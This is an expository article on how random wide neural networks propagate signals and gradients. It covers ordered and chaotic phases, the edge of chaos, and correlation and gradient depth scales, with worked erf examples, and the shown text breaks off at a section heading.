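# The depth scale of random neural networks and whether it limits how deep a network can be trained

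## Wide random networks and their ordered and chaotic phases

A random neural network is one that has not been trained, so its parameters are still random. Its depth scale is the number of layers over which it loses much of its information about how similar two inputs were. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues proposed in *Deep Information Propagation* (2016) that the depth scale limits how deep a network can be and still learn.

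A plain network of 50 layers may learn to recognise handwritten digits, while a network of 200 layers with the same settings for its random initial weights may fail to learn even the images it trains on, even though extra layers should let it represent more functions. Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of 10 to 300 layers and found that the greatest depth at which training worked depended strongly on these settings. They explain this with a theory of how a random network transforms its inputs.

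### The network and its random start

A fully connected network is a stack of L layers with N neurons in each. L is the depth of the network and N its width. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of all the neurons in the layer before by numbers called weights, adds up the products, and adds one more number, its bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation, h. The neuron then applies a fixed function φ, the activation function, and passes the value on. For neuron i of layer l + 1,

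h_i(l+1) = Σ_j W_ij φ(h_j(l)) + b_i,

where the sum runs over the N neurons of layer l. The main example below is φ = tanh, an S-shaped curve that is almost a straight line near zero and flattens out at −1 and +1.

Training adjusts the network's weights and biases to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training data. Gradient descent computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight and bias, moves each a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Backpropagation computes these derivatives by applying the chain rule from the output back to the input, one layer at a time. The derivative for a weight in an early layer therefore contains a factor from every layer above it. According to the survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), Hochreiter's 1991 diploma thesis identified vanishing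 or exploding gradients as a major reason deep networks were hard to train. Bengio and coworkers later described a related dilemma, in which either the network's dynamics are not robust to noise or the gradients vanish.

Gradient descent needs starting values for the weights and biases, and choosing them is called initialisation. In the standard scheme, these values are independent random numbers with mean zero. The weights have variance σ_w²/N, where N is the number of neurons in a layer, and the biases have variance σ_b². Dividing by N keeps the typical size of the sum over N neurons roughly the same for any layer width. The scheme then has two parameters to choose, σ_w² and σ_b².

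Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, gives two reasons to study the statistics of random networks, even though these networks are of no use for any task. First, nearly all training in practice starts from a random network, so its properties are the initial conditions of the optimisation. Second, in some regimes a network with far more parameters than data points can fit the data while each parameter hardly changes, so the statistics at the start persist throughout training.

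### Why infinite width makes pre-activations Gaussian

Every pre-activation in a random network is a sum of N random terms plus a random bias. By the central limit theorem, this sum approaches a Gaussian (normal) distribution as N grows. Radford Neal made this argument in 1994 for networks with a single hidden layer between input and output. In *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017), Lee, Bahri and colleagues extended it to deep networks by induction. If the pre-activations of one layer are independent Gaussians, then each pre-activation of the next layer is a sum of independent terms with identical distributions, so it is Gaussian too.

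Lee and colleagues made the layers infinitely wide one after another. When all widths grow together there is a complication, because the neurons in a layer all read the same previous layer and so are not independent of one another. Hanin deals with this by first holding the previous layer fixed. The neurons of the next layer are then independent, since each has its own weights, and each is close to Gaussian with variance

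σ_w² · (1/N) Σ_j φ(h_j)² + σ_b².

For a single input, the shared randomness enters through this variance, which contains an average over N neurons. As N grows, the average converges to its expected value, so the shared randomness disappears and the neurons become independent. Most of Hanin's proof shows that the neurons of the previous layer depend on one another weakly enough for this to happen. The limit is the same for any weight distribution with the right mean and variance and finite higher moments, but the biases must be Gaussian.

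As *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks* (2023) points out, the mean and covariance completely determine a Gaussian distribution. The means here are all zero, so we can follow one input through the network by tracking only its variance, and two inputs by tracking their variances and covariance. This description is called the mean-field theory of random networks. It applies at infinite width, where averages over a layer's neurons equal their expected values. It also assumes that depth stays fixed as width grows. If the two grow in proportion, the last layer is no longer Gaussian.

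### The map for the signal size

Let q be the signal size, the mean square of a layer's pre-activations for one input. Replacing the average over neurons in the variance formula by its expected value gives the signal size of the next layer:

q → σ_w² E[φ(√q z)²] + σ_b².

Here z is a standard Gaussian variable, so √q z has the same distribution as a pre-activation in the current layer, and E is the average over z. The first term comes from the weights and the second from the biases. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) derived this map and the two-input map below in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, and used them to analyse deep random networks.

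A fixed point of a map is a value that the map leaves unchanged. Whether the signal size q settles there depends on the slope of the map at that point. If q differs from a fixed point q* by a small amount ε, after one layer it differs by about ε times the slope. When the slope is between −1 and 1, the difference shrinks with every layer and the fixed point is stable. When the slope is larger than 1, the difference grows.

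Poole and colleagues found that a tanh network with any nonzero bias variance has exactly one fixed point, which is positive and stable. With no biases, the result depends on the weights. If σ_w² is below 1, every layer shrinks the signal and q goes to zero; above 1, zero becomes unstable and q settles at a positive value. The signal size often settles within four layers. Bukva, de Gier and colleagues (2023), in *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks*, started tanh networks with σ_w² = 1.76 and σ_b² = 0.05 from six different signal sizes, and the distributions of the neurons' outputs became the same within about five layers. The fixed point for these networks is q* ≈ 0.57, where the mean square of the neurons' outputs is about 0.295, and 1.76 × 0.295 + 0.05 gives 0.57 again.

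So a deep tanh network retains almost no information about the magnitude of its input. An image classifier can work without this information as long as it preserves which inputs are similar to each other.

### The map for the correlation of two inputs

Feed two inputs to the same network, and let h and h′ be their pre-activations in some layer. The correlation c is the average of the product hh′ over the layer's neurons, divided by the square root of the product of the two signal sizes. It is 1 if the pre-activations are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Because the signal sizes settle much sooner than the correlation does, Poole and colleagues set both of them to q*. The correlation then changes from layer to layer as

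c → ( σ_w² E[φ(u₁) φ(u₂)] + σ_b² ) / q*,

with u₁ = √q* z₁ and u₂ = √q* (c z₁ + √(1−c²) z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are independent standard Gaussians. This recipe for u₁ and u₂ produces two Gaussian variables with variance q* and correlation c, as the pre-activations of the two inputs have. The bias variance appears in full because both inputs meet the same biases, which makes them more alike.

The value c = 1 is always a fixed point of this map. Setting c = 1 makes u₂ equal to u₁, the numerator turns into the signal-size map evaluated at q*, and that map returns q*. Dividing by q* gives 1. In terms of the network, two identical inputs pass through identical weights and biases and remain identical. (Dropout, a training method that switches off neurons at random, breaks this rule because each input loses different neurons.)

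What matters is the stability of this fixed point, and a short calculation gives the slope there. Take two inputs so similar that their pre-activations at neuron j differ by only a small δ_j. The neuron's two outputs then differ by about φ′(h_j) δ_j, where φ′ is the derivative of the activation function. In the next layer the biases cancel from the difference, and the random weights turn the mean squared difference into

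σ_w² E[φ′(h)² δ²].

For two Gaussian variables of equal variance, the difference is independent of the midpoint between them. The expectation therefore splits, to leading order, into E[φ′(h)²] times the old mean squared difference. Each layer multiplies the squared distance between the two inputs by

χ_1 = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²].

When both signals have size q*, the squared distance between them is 2q*(1 − c). The gap 1 − c therefore changes by the same factor, so χ_1 is the slope of the correlation map at c = 1. Poole and colleagues obtained the same expression by differentiating the map directly. χ_1 also determines how the squared size of gradients changes as they travel back through the network.

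If χ_1 is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, where the fixed point at c = 1 is stable. Inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers, so a deep enough network gives nearly the same output for all of them.

The arithmetic is easy for a linear network, where φ(h) = h. With σ_w² = 0.9 and σ_b² = 0.05, the signal size settles at q* = 0.5, since 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.5, and the correlation map becomes c → 0.9c + 0.1. Each layer therefore shrinks the gap 1 − c by a tenth. If two inputs begin with a correlation of 0.6, their gap falls from 0.4 to about 0.002 after 50 layers and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ after 200. The last layer of the 200-layer network has hardly any difference left between the two inputs to use.

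If χ_1 is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, and a small difference between inputs grows from layer to layer. In a tanh network this growth eventually stops, because the signal size stays at q*. The graph of the correlation map shows where it stops. At c = 0, u₁ and u₂ are independent and their tanh values average to zero, so the map returns σ_b²/q*, which is positive if there are biases. The graph therefore starts above the diagonal on which input and output are equal. Because its slope at c = 1 is greater than 1, it is below the diagonal just before c = 1. It must therefore cross the diagonal at a second fixed point c* < 1, which is stable.

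The chaotic phase also destroys information about how similar two inputs were. If their initial correlation is 0.99, it falls toward c*, while a correlation that starts below c* rises toward it. After enough layers both pairs have nearly the same correlation, and the network no longer distinguishes inputs that started out similar from those that did not. In Poole and colleagues' simulations of tanh networks with 1000 neurons per layer, correlations typically took about 20 layers to come near their fixed point.

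### The edge of chaos for tanh

The two phases meet where χ_1 = 1. On a chart with σ_w² along one axis and σ_b² along the other, this condition draws a line, the edge of chaos. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, gives a convenient way to calculate it. Choose a value for q*. The condition χ_1 = 1 then fixes the weight variance, and the requirement that q* be a fixed point fixes the bias variance:

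σ_w² = 1 / E[φ′(√q* z)²],  σ_b² = q* − σ_w² E[φ(√q* z)²].

Raising q* from zero traces out the line. At q* = 0 every pre-activation is zero, where tanh has slope 1, so the line starts at (σ_w², σ_b²) = (1, 0). Bukva and colleagues proved that the line is tangent to the σ_b² = 0 axis at this point. In *Critical initialization destabilizes higher input derivatives in wide scalar-input networks*, Singh and Singh (2026) calculate σ_w² = 1.760955 and q* = 0.570048 for σ_b² = 0.05. A little further along, Bukva and colleagues find the point (2.00, 0.104), with q* ≈ 0.82.

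At σ_b² = 0.05, tanh networks are ordered when the weight variance σ_w² is below about 1.76 and chaotic when it is above. A larger bias variance moves this boundary to a larger weight variance, because biases increase the signal size and push more neurons into the flat parts of tanh. The derivative φ′ is small there, which lowers χ_1, so σ_w² has to be larger to bring χ_1 back up to 1.

Poole and colleagues describe this as a competition between the biases, which make the two inputs more similar by adding the same random numbers to both, and the weights and nonlinearity, which make them less similar. Just inside the chaotic phase, these effects nearly balance and c* is slightly below 1. As σ_w² increases further, the effect of the weights dominates and c* falls towards zero, where even similar inputs end up uncorrelated.

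The edge of chaos depends on the activation function. For ReLU, which replaces negative pre-activations with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, it is a single point rather than a line. Bukva and colleagues also calculated the edge for swish, a smooth relative of ReLU, and found that the bias variance along it falls as the weight variance increases, whereas for tanh it rises. In a network of finite width, the typical boundary lies at a somewhat larger σ_w² than mean-field theory predicts.

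### What Poole and colleagues found in the chaotic phase

Poole and colleagues wanted to know what depth adds to the range of functions a network can compute. They found that depth adds most in the chaotic phase, so that phase interested them, even though the word "chaos" may suggest it should be avoided.

Their test case was a circle of inputs. As the circle passes through a random network, it becomes a curve in the N-dimensional space of each layer. In the chaotic phase, every layer multiplies the squared length of each small piece of the curve by χ_1, so the curve's length grows exponentially with depth. Stretching alone would flatten the curve, just as a larger circle bends less at each point, but the bends in tanh add new curvature in every layer. The local curvature therefore settles at a positive value while the length keeps growing, which makes the curve long and tangled. In the ordered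 phase, the circle contracts instead.

Widening a network with one hidden layer cannot achieve the same. Poole and colleagues proved an upper limit on the length of the curve for bounded activation functions that never decrease. For the circle and tanh, this limit grows only as the square root of the width, once the length is divided by √N to compare layers of different sizes. The researchers also fitted a random target function by linear regression on the outputs of random networks. Deep networks captured its rapid variations, but a single hidden layer did not, even with 10,000 neurons.

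These results show what random networks can express. They don't show whether gradient descent can use that expressive power, and there is some reason to doubt it, since the stretching that produces the tangled curve also erases the original similarities between inputs. Surya Ganguli and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who both worked on these results, studied training later in 2016 with Schoenholz and Justin Gilmer, starting with how many layers each of the two maps needs to converge.

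## The depth scales and how to calculate them

Schoenholz and colleagues first iterated the two maps numerically. They gave both inputs a signal size of 0.8 and the pair a correlation of 0.6, set the bias variance to 0.05, and recorded how far q and c were from q* and c* after each layer. On a logarithmic scale, both distances fell along straight lines over many orders of magnitude. This means each distance shrank by a constant fraction per layer, so a single number describes its rate of decay.

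### From a slope to a number of layers

Near a fixed point, each layer multiplies a small deviation by the slope of the map there. Call the slope s and suppose it lies between 0 and 1. After l layers, a deviation that began as ε has become

ε sˡ = ε e^(−l/ξ), with ξ = −1/ln s.

The depth scale ξ is the number of layers over which the deviation falls by a factor of e, to about 37% of its earlier value. A slope s of 0.5 gives a depth scale of 1.4 layers, 0.9 gives 9.5 and 0.99 gives 99.5. For slopes close to 1, ξ is approximately 1/(1 − s), so halving the gap between the slope and 1 doubles the depth scale. *Dropout Universality* (Fernandez Sarmiento, 2026) compares the depth scale to a half-life, though the actual half-life is ξ ln 2, or about 0.69ξ.

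The slope of the signal-size map at q* determines the variance depth scale ξ_q, and the slope of the correlation map at c* determines the correlation depth scale ξ_c.

### The slope of the signal-size map

Put q = q* + ε into the map q → σ_w² E[φ(√q z)²] + σ_b². To first order, √(q* + ε) is √q* + ε/(2√q*), so the argument of φ shifts by εz/(2√q*). The square φ² then changes by 2φφ′ times this shift, and the deviation in the next layer is

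ε → ε (σ_w²/√q*) E[z φ(√q* z) φ′(√q* z)].

The factor z can be removed with a standard identity for Gaussian variables, E[z f(z)] = E[f′(z)], which follows from integration by parts. Here f is the product φφ′, whose derivative with respect to z is √q* (φ′² + φφ″). The factors √q* cancel and leave

ε → ε ( χ_1 + σ_w² E[φ(√q* z) φ″(√q* z)] ).

The expression in brackets is the slope, and ξ_q is −1 divided by the logarithm of the slope. The first term of the slope is χ_1, which also multiplies small squared distances between inputs. The second term comes from the curvature of the activation function. For tanh, φ″ = −2φφ′, so φφ″ = −2φ²φ′, which is never positive. The flattening of tanh therefore pulls the signal size back towards q*.

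On the edge of chaos, the curvature term has a large effect. At the point on the tanh edge with σ_b² = 0.05, σ_w² is 1.761 and E[tanh²] is 0.295. Since φ′ = 1 − tanh², the condition χ_1 = 1 gives E[(1 − tanh²)²] = 0.568, so E[tanh⁴] = 0.159. The curvature term, −2σ_w² E[tanh²(1 − tanh²)], is then about −0.48. Adding it to χ_1 = 1 gives a slope s of 0.52, so ξ_q is 1.5 layers. Caesar uses the simpler estimate 1/(1 − s) for the number of layers the signal needs to settle, which gives 2.1 here.

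### The slope of the correlation map

For the correlation, assume that both signal sizes have already reached q*, and put c = c* + ε. The first input's Gaussian variable u₁ = √q* z₁ does not depend on c. The second, u₂ = √q* (c z₁ + √(1−c²) z₂), shifts by √q* ε (z₁ − c* z₂/√(1−c*²)). To first order the map therefore gives

ε → ε (σ_w²/√q*) E[ φ(u₁) φ′(u₂) ( z₁ − c* z₂/√(1−c*²) ) ].

Now use the Gaussian identity once for each variable. Because z₁ appears in both u₁ and u₂, its term turns into two pieces:

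√q* E[φ′(u₁) φ′(u₂)] + √q* c* E[φ(u₁) φ″(u₂)].

The variable z₂ appears only in u₂. Its term produces √q* √(1−c*²) E[φ(u₁) φ″(u₂)], and multiplying this by c*/√(1−c*²) gives exactly the second piece above. The two cancel, and what is left is

ε → ε χ_c*, with χ_c* = σ_w² E[φ′(u₁) φ′(u₂)].

The correlation depth scale is ξ_c = −1/ln χ_c*. No curvature term survives, since this calculation holds the signal sizes fixed.

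In the ordered phase c* is 1, so u₁ and u₂ are the same variable and χ_c* equals χ_1. The expansion above divides by √(1−c*²), which is zero here, so Schoenholz and colleagues treat this case separately and get the same slope. The slope has a minus sign in their appendix, which must be a mistake, because the gap 1 − c would change sign at every layer and the correlation would rise above 1. The argument about small squared distances in the previous section gives χ_1 directly, with the right sign.

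Treating the signal sizes as settled still needs justification. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille, 2026) linearises the maps for both signal sizes and the covariance together. The covariance in one layer has no effect on the signal sizes in the next, so the matrix of derivatives has only zeros below its diagonal. Its eigenvalues are therefore its diagonal entries, which are the slope of the signal-size map (once for each input) and χ_c*. These give the same decay rates as treating each quantity alone, and after enough layers only the slowest decay matters. As long as ξ_q is shorter than ξ_c, the late decay of the correlation follows ξ_c even if the signal sizes started far from q*.

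### Why ξ_c diverges at the edge of chaos and ξ_q stays short

As the weight variance approaches the edge from the ordered side, χ_1 rises to 1, its logarithm goes to zero, and ξ_c grows without limit. On the chaotic side χ_1 is above 1, but the relevant slope is the one at the other fixed point, c* < 1. Caesar expands the correlation map to second order near c = 1, which shows what happens there. In terms of the gap g = 1 − c, the map is

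g → χ_1 g − κ g²,

where κ is a positive number that depends on the curvature of φ. Besides g = 0, this map has the fixed point g* = (χ_1 − 1)/κ. Its slope there is χ_1 − 2κg*, which is 2 − χ_1. Just inside the chaotic phase, χ_c* is therefore as far below 1 as χ_1 is above it, and on both sides of the edge ξ_c is approximately 1/|χ_1 − 1|.

Exactly at the edge of chaos, the slope is 1 and a first-order calculation predicts no decay. The correlation still approaches its fixed point, but *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) describe the approach as algebraic, much slower than exponential. Schoenholz and colleagues note that ξ_c diverges at any order-to-chaos transition, whatever the activation function, provided q* and c* exist.

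For tanh networks with biases, ξ_q stays finite at the transition because the curvature term keeps the slope of the signal-size map well below 1. According to *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023), the signal size generally converges without any sign of the transition, except when the bias variance is zero.

In a tanh network without biases and with σ_w² below 1, q* is zero. The curvature term vanishes because tanh(0) = 0, and both slopes equal σ_w². At the end of the edge of chaos, (σ_w², σ_b²) = (1, 0), both slopes reach 1 and both depth scales diverge. Below σ_w² = 1, the derivation of ξ_c fails because the correlation map divides by q*. Combette and colleagues explain that the signal sizes and the covariance shrink to zero at the same rate, so their ratio, the correlation, can settle at a value that still depends on the inputs.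 This is of little practical use because the signals soon become too small to distinguish from zero in computer arithmetic.

ReLU is a different kind of exception. It has no curvature away from zero, and its output at zero is zero, so the term φφ″ contributes nothing and both slopes equal σ_w²/2. With σ_w² = 1.8 and nonzero bias variance, for example, both depth scales are 9.5 layers. Fernandez Sarmiento points out that the two scales coincide for ReLU and go to infinity together. For tanh and similar functions, the signal size settles long before the correlation does, but this doesn't happen for ReLU.

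### The numerical check

Schoenholz and colleagues tested both formulas with σ_w² between 0.1 and 3 and σ_b² between 0.01 and 0.3, iterating the maps from the same starting values as before. For each setting, they fitted an exponential curve to the distances from the fixed point and compared the fitted depth scale with the calculated one. The fitted and calculated values agreed well for both scales. The fitted ξ_q was short everywhere, while the fitted ξ_c rose steeply on both sides of the edge of chaos.

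This confirms the linearisation and shows that the exponential decay sets in early enough to be seen. It does not test whether real networks follow the maps, because the fitted data came from the infinite-width maps themselves. The simulations by Poole and colleagues are better evidence that they do, because the simulated correlations stayed close to the predicted curves. Poole and colleagues also explain the difference in speed graphically. The graph of the correlation map lies closer to the diagonal than that of the signal-size map, so each step towards the fixed point is smaller.

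### A worked example with the error function

For tanh the Gaussian averages have no closed form and need numerical integration. The error function,

erf(z) = (2/√π) ∫₀ᶻ e^(−t²) dt,

is also an S-shaped curve between −1 and +1, and its averages are simple enough for a pocket calculator. Williams derived them in 1996. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) reprints them, as do Tirer, Bruna and Giryes (2020), in *Kernel-Based Smoothness Analysis of Residual Networks*. With these averages the two maps become

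q → (2σ_w²/π) arcsin( 2q/(1+2q) ) + σ_b²,

c → [ (2σ_w²/π) arcsin( 2q*c/(1+2q*) ) + σ_b² ] / q*,

and the slope of the correlation map at any c is

(4σ_w²/π) / √( (1+2q*)² − (2q*c)² ).

At c = 1 the square root simplifies to √(1+4q*), so χ_1 = (4σ_w²/π)/√(1+4q*). The slope of the signal-size map at q* is χ_1/(1+2q*).

Erdmenger, Grosvenor and Jefferson (2021), in *Towards quantifying information flows*, calculate q* first, then c*, then ξ_c. q* can be found by applying the signal-size map repeatedly to any starting value. With σ_w² = 1, σ_b² = 0.05 and a starting value of 0.5, the results are 0.383, 0.336, 0.313 and 0.302, and they settle at q* = 0.288. Each repetition corresponds to one layer, so the rate of convergence determines the variance depth scale, ξ_q. The distance from q* is multiplied by 0.45 in the first step, then by 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54. The formula for the slope gives the limit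 of these factors, 0.868/1.577 = 0.550, and from it ξ_q = 1.7 layers.

Next, χ_1 = 1.273/√(1 + 4 × 0.288) = 0.868. This is below 1, so the network is ordered and c* = 1. The natural logarithm of 0.868 is −0.142, so ξ_c is 7.0 layers.

With σ_w² = 2, the signal size settles at q* = 0.966 and χ_1 is 1.155. The network is therefore chaotic, so we also have to find c* by iterating the correlation map. Starting from c = 0.5, it takes about fifty iterations to get c* = 0.434 correct to three digits, whereas q* took only a few. The slope of the map at c* is 2.546/√(2.932² − 0.839²) = 0.906, which gives ξ_c = 10.2 layers.

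The table gives results for six weight variances, all at σ_b² = 0.05. Its last column contains −1/ln χ_1, which agrees with ξ_c only in the ordered phase.

| σ_w² | q* | ξ_q | χ_1 | c* | χ_c* | ξ_c | −1/ln χ_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.195 | 1.7 | 0.764 | 1 | 0.764 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 1.0 | 0.288 | 1.7 | 0.868 | 1 | 0.868 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 1.3 | 0.467 | 1.5 | 0.977 | 1 | 0.977 | 43 | 43 |
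| 1.376 (edge) | 0.517 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | infinite | infinite |
| 1.5 | 0.602 | 1.3 | 1.035 | 0.82 | 0.970 | 32 | −29 |
| 2.0 | 0.966 | 1.1 | 1.155 | 0.434 | 0.906 | 10.2 | −7.0 |

For erf, the edge lies at a smaller weight variance than the 1.761 for tanh because erf is steeper at zero, with slope 1.128 instead of 1. Near the edge, ξ_c is very sensitive to the weight variance. Raising σ_w² from 1.0 to 1.3 multiplies ξ_c by six and slightly decreases ξ_q.

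For erf, one can also prove that ξ_q is the shorter of the two depth scales for any choice of the two variances that gives a positive q*. The slope of the signal-size map is 4σ_w²/π divided by (1+2q*)√(1+4q*), which is greater than 1+2q*. χ_c* has the same numerator, but its denominator is √((1+2q*)² − (2q*c*)²), which is at most 1+2q*. χ_c* is therefore the larger slope, so the assumption that the signal sizes settle first holds.

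### Why ξ_c is not a cutoff

The deviation shrinks gradually, with no abrupt change at layer ξ_c. About 37% of it remains at that layer, 5% after 3ξ_c layers, and 0.25% after 6ξ_c, the multiple that Schoenholz and colleagues later compared with the depth at which training fails. In the erf network with σ_w² = 1, 6ξ_c is 42 layers. Two inputs with an initial correlation of 0.6 still differ at that depth, with 1 − c roughly 0.001.

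In exact arithmetic, the difference shrinks with depth but never reaches zero. The slope of the erf correlation map is positive everywhere, so two pairs with different correlations in one layer have different correlations in the next, and one could recover the original correlation by running the map backwards. How small the difference can get and still be usable depends on what has to use it, and mean-field theory alone doesn't give a threshold.

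The depth scale also describes only the late part of the decay, when c is already near c*. This matters most in the chaotic phase for inputs that start out very similar. At σ_w² = 2, ξ_c is 10.2 and the correlation should converge to 0.434. If a pair starts at 0.99, its gap 1 − c first has to grow away from the unstable fixed point at c = 1, by about 15% per layer, and the correlation is still 0.87 after 20 layers. Its distance from c* has fallen by only about a fifth, whereas exponential decay with depth scale ξ_c would have reduced it by 86%. The number of layers such a pair needs to get close to c* therefore depends on its starting correlation and χ_1 as well as on ξ_c.

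The "information" in the title of *Deep Information Propagation* is the correlation between two inputs, and other measures behave differently. Erdmenger and colleagues calculated the relative entropy, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the neurons of the first layer and those of later layers. It rose with depth and levelled off, and they found no sign that it responded to the transition between order and chaos.

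### Two quantities called the correlation length

In the ordered phase, −1/ln χ_1 equals ξ_c, and several papers use −1/ln χ_1 as a general definition. Bukva and colleagues define the correlation length this way and identify it with Schoenholz and colleagues' ξ_c. They warn that it cannot serve as a length in the chaotic phase, where they describe it as complex-valued. It is actually real and negative there, because χ_1 is above 1 and its logarithm is positive. Two of Bukva's coauthors, Grosvenor and Jefferson, had used the full formula with χ_c* in their earlier paper with Erdmenger. *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks using Partial Jacobians* (Doshi, He and Gromov, 2021) takes the absolute value, 1/|ln χ_1|, and also calls it the correlation length.

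With the absolute value, 1/|ln χ_1| is a valid depth scale in both phases, but it measures how fast a very small difference between inputs grows or shrinks. It is also the scale for the size of gradients, |ξ_∇|. Using it in place of ξ_c causes little error close to the edge, because there χ_c* is approximately 2 − χ_1 and the two scales are nearly equal. In the table they are 32 and 29 layers at σ_w² = 1.5, and 10.2 and 7.0 at σ_w² = 2. The relative difference keeps growing at larger σ_w². As the weight variance of an erf network increases without limit, c* goes to zero and χ_c* approaches 2/π, so ξ_c never falls below about 2.2 layers. Meanwhile, χ_1 grows in proportion to σ_w, so 1/|ln χ_1| goes to zero.

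Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2020), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish the two quantities and add a third for the chaotic phase, −1/ln(χ_c*/χ_1), which they use to predict accuracy on new data. In the erf network with σ_w² = 2, this third quantity is 4.1 layers. Describing this network as "three correlation lengths deep" could therefore mean about 31, 21 or 12 layers, depending on which formula is used.

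### An untrained network and no data

ξ_c depends on the two variances and the activation function, but not on the images, labels or loss. The data matter only through the correlations between pairs of inputs at the first layer, which set the size of the initial deviation from the fixed point. Near the fixed point, the deviation decays at the same rate for all pairs. Schoenholz and colleagues could therefore propose the same depth limit for every dataset.

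The formula also assumes that the weights are independent random numbers, which is true only before training. Gradient descent could change the weights so that later layers amplify the small remaining differences or earlier layers stop shrinking them. How far it can do this depends partly on the size of the derivatives that reach the early layers.

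## How gradients shrink or grow on the way back

Gradient descent can train the early layers of a deep network only if usable derivatives reach them, and each layer's random weights change the size of the derivatives as they pass backward through it. Schoenholz and colleagues calculated the rate of this change, which depends on χ_1, the same number that determines whether nearby inputs merge or separate.

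### The backward recursion

The error signal δ_i(l) of neuron i in layer l is the derivative of the loss with respect to the neuron's pre-activation h_i(l). The weight W_ij connects neuron j of layer l to neuron i of layer l + 1 and affects the loss only through h_i(l+1), so the derivative of the loss with respect to W_ij is δ_i(l+1) φ(h_j(l)). Once the signal size has settled, the mean square of φ(h_j(l)) is steady, so the weight gradients shrink or grow from layer to layer as the error signals do.

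The chain rule gives the error signal of one layer from those of the layer above:

δ_j(l) = φ′(h_j(l)) Σ_i W_ij δ_i(l+1).

To find its mean square, suppose for now that the weights in this sum are independent of the error signals and of h_j(l). The weights have mean zero, so products of two different terms average to zero. That leaves N squared terms, each with a weight variance of σ_w²/N, and therefore

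E[δ(l)²] = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²] E[δ(l+1)²] = χ_1 E[δ(l+1)²].

From the last layer back to layer l, the mean square of the error signals changes by a factor of χ_1^(L−l). The error signals are usually not Gaussian, even in very wide networks, but the calculation depends only on their mean squares.

This result is for layers of equal width. If the widths differ, the factor becomes χ_1 N_(l+1)/N_l, because the same total is spread over a different number of neurons. Philipp, Song and Carbonell (2017) note in *The exploding gradient problem demystified* that changing the widths can greatly alter the individual components of a gradient while hardly affecting its length.

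### Vanishing, stable and exploding gradients

The gradient depth scale, |ξ_∇| = 1/|ln χ_1|, is the number of layers over which the squared gradient changes by a factor of e. Gradients vanish on the way back in the ordered phase, where χ_1 is below 1, and explode in the chaotic phase, where it is above 1. At the edge of chaos, the mean squared gradient stays the same at any depth, though the gradient in a typical finite-width network can behave differently.

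For the erf networks from the previous section, with σ_b² = 0.05, the last two columns give the factors by which the gradient changes over 200 layers.

| σ_w² | Phase | χ_1 | Squared gradient | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | ordered | 0.868 | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1.376 | edge of chaos | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.0 | chaotic | 1.155 | 3 × 10¹² | 1.8 × 10⁶ |

The gradient's size is the square root of the squared gradient, so on a logarithmic scale it changes half as fast. For both σ_w² = 1.0 and σ_w² = 2.0, |ξ_∇| is about 7.0 layers, so the size changes by a factor of e every 14 layers. Gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient's size, so the last column shows how unequal the steps are. With σ_w² = 1.0, the weights in the first layer of a 200-layer network move about a million times more slowly than those in the last.

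### Why distances and gradients share a factor

Changing a weight in layer l slightly changes that layer's pre-activations, as if the network had received a slightly different input there. Schoenholz and colleagues use this to explain the three regimes. In the ordered phase, the later layers map the original and altered signals to almost the same output, so the loss hardly changes and its derivative is small. In the chaotic phase, the later layers drive the two signals apart, so the derivative is large.

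The factor is exactly the same forward and backward because both passes use the same matrix. A small difference between two inputs passes from layer l to layer l + 1 through the matrix with entries W_ij φ′(h_j), and backpropagation multiplies the error signals by the transpose of this matrix. An N-by-N matrix multiplies the squared length of a randomly oriented vector by, on average, the sum of the matrix's squared entries divided by N. Transposing the matrix does not change that sum, which here is N² × (σ_w²/N) × E[φ′²] = Nχ_1, so the average factor is χ_1 both ways. This is an average over directions, and the matrix may stretch some directions much more than others.

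### Do two inputs produce similar gradients?

Training uses many examples, so it also matters how their gradients relate to each other. Take two inputs a and b with error signals δ_a and δ_b. Multiplying their two recursions together and averaging gives

E[δ_a(l) δ_b(l)] = σ_w² E[φ′(u₁) φ′(u₂)] E[δ_a(l+1) δ_b(l+1)],

where u₁ and u₂ are Gaussian variables with the correlation that the two inputs have in layer l. The factor is the slope of the correlation map at that correlation. Once the correlation has settled at c*, the slope is χ_c*, so Schoenholz and colleagues conclude that the covariance of the two gradients decays over ξ_c layers.

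In the ordered phase, χ_c* equals χ_1, so the depth scales ξ_c and ξ_∇ are equal. In the chaotic phase, the squared gradient grows while the covariance shrinks. At σ_w² = 2.0, the scales are |ξ_∇| ≈ 7.0 layers for the squared gradient and ξ_c ≈ 10.2 layers for the covariance, so over 30 layers the squared gradient becomes about 75 times larger and the covariance about 19 times smaller.

Dividing the covariance by the squared gradient gives the correlation between the error signals, which shows whether they point in similar directions. In the chaotic phase each layer multiplies this correlation by χ_c*/χ_1, or 0.785 in this example, so over 30 layers it falls to about 0.0007 of its value at the output. Xiao and colleagues' depth scale of 4.1 layers describes this decay. In the ordered phase the ratio is 1, so the gradients' directions remain as similar as before even as the gradients shrink.

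These rates assume that the correlation between the inputs is already near c*, which takes many layers for very similar inputs in the chaotic phase. In the erf network with σ_w² = 2.0, the slope of the correlation map is above 1 wherever the correlation exceeds about 0.75. The covariance of the gradients for two very similar inputs therefore grows on the way back through the early layers, where their correlation is still above this value.

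### Why agreement between gradients matters

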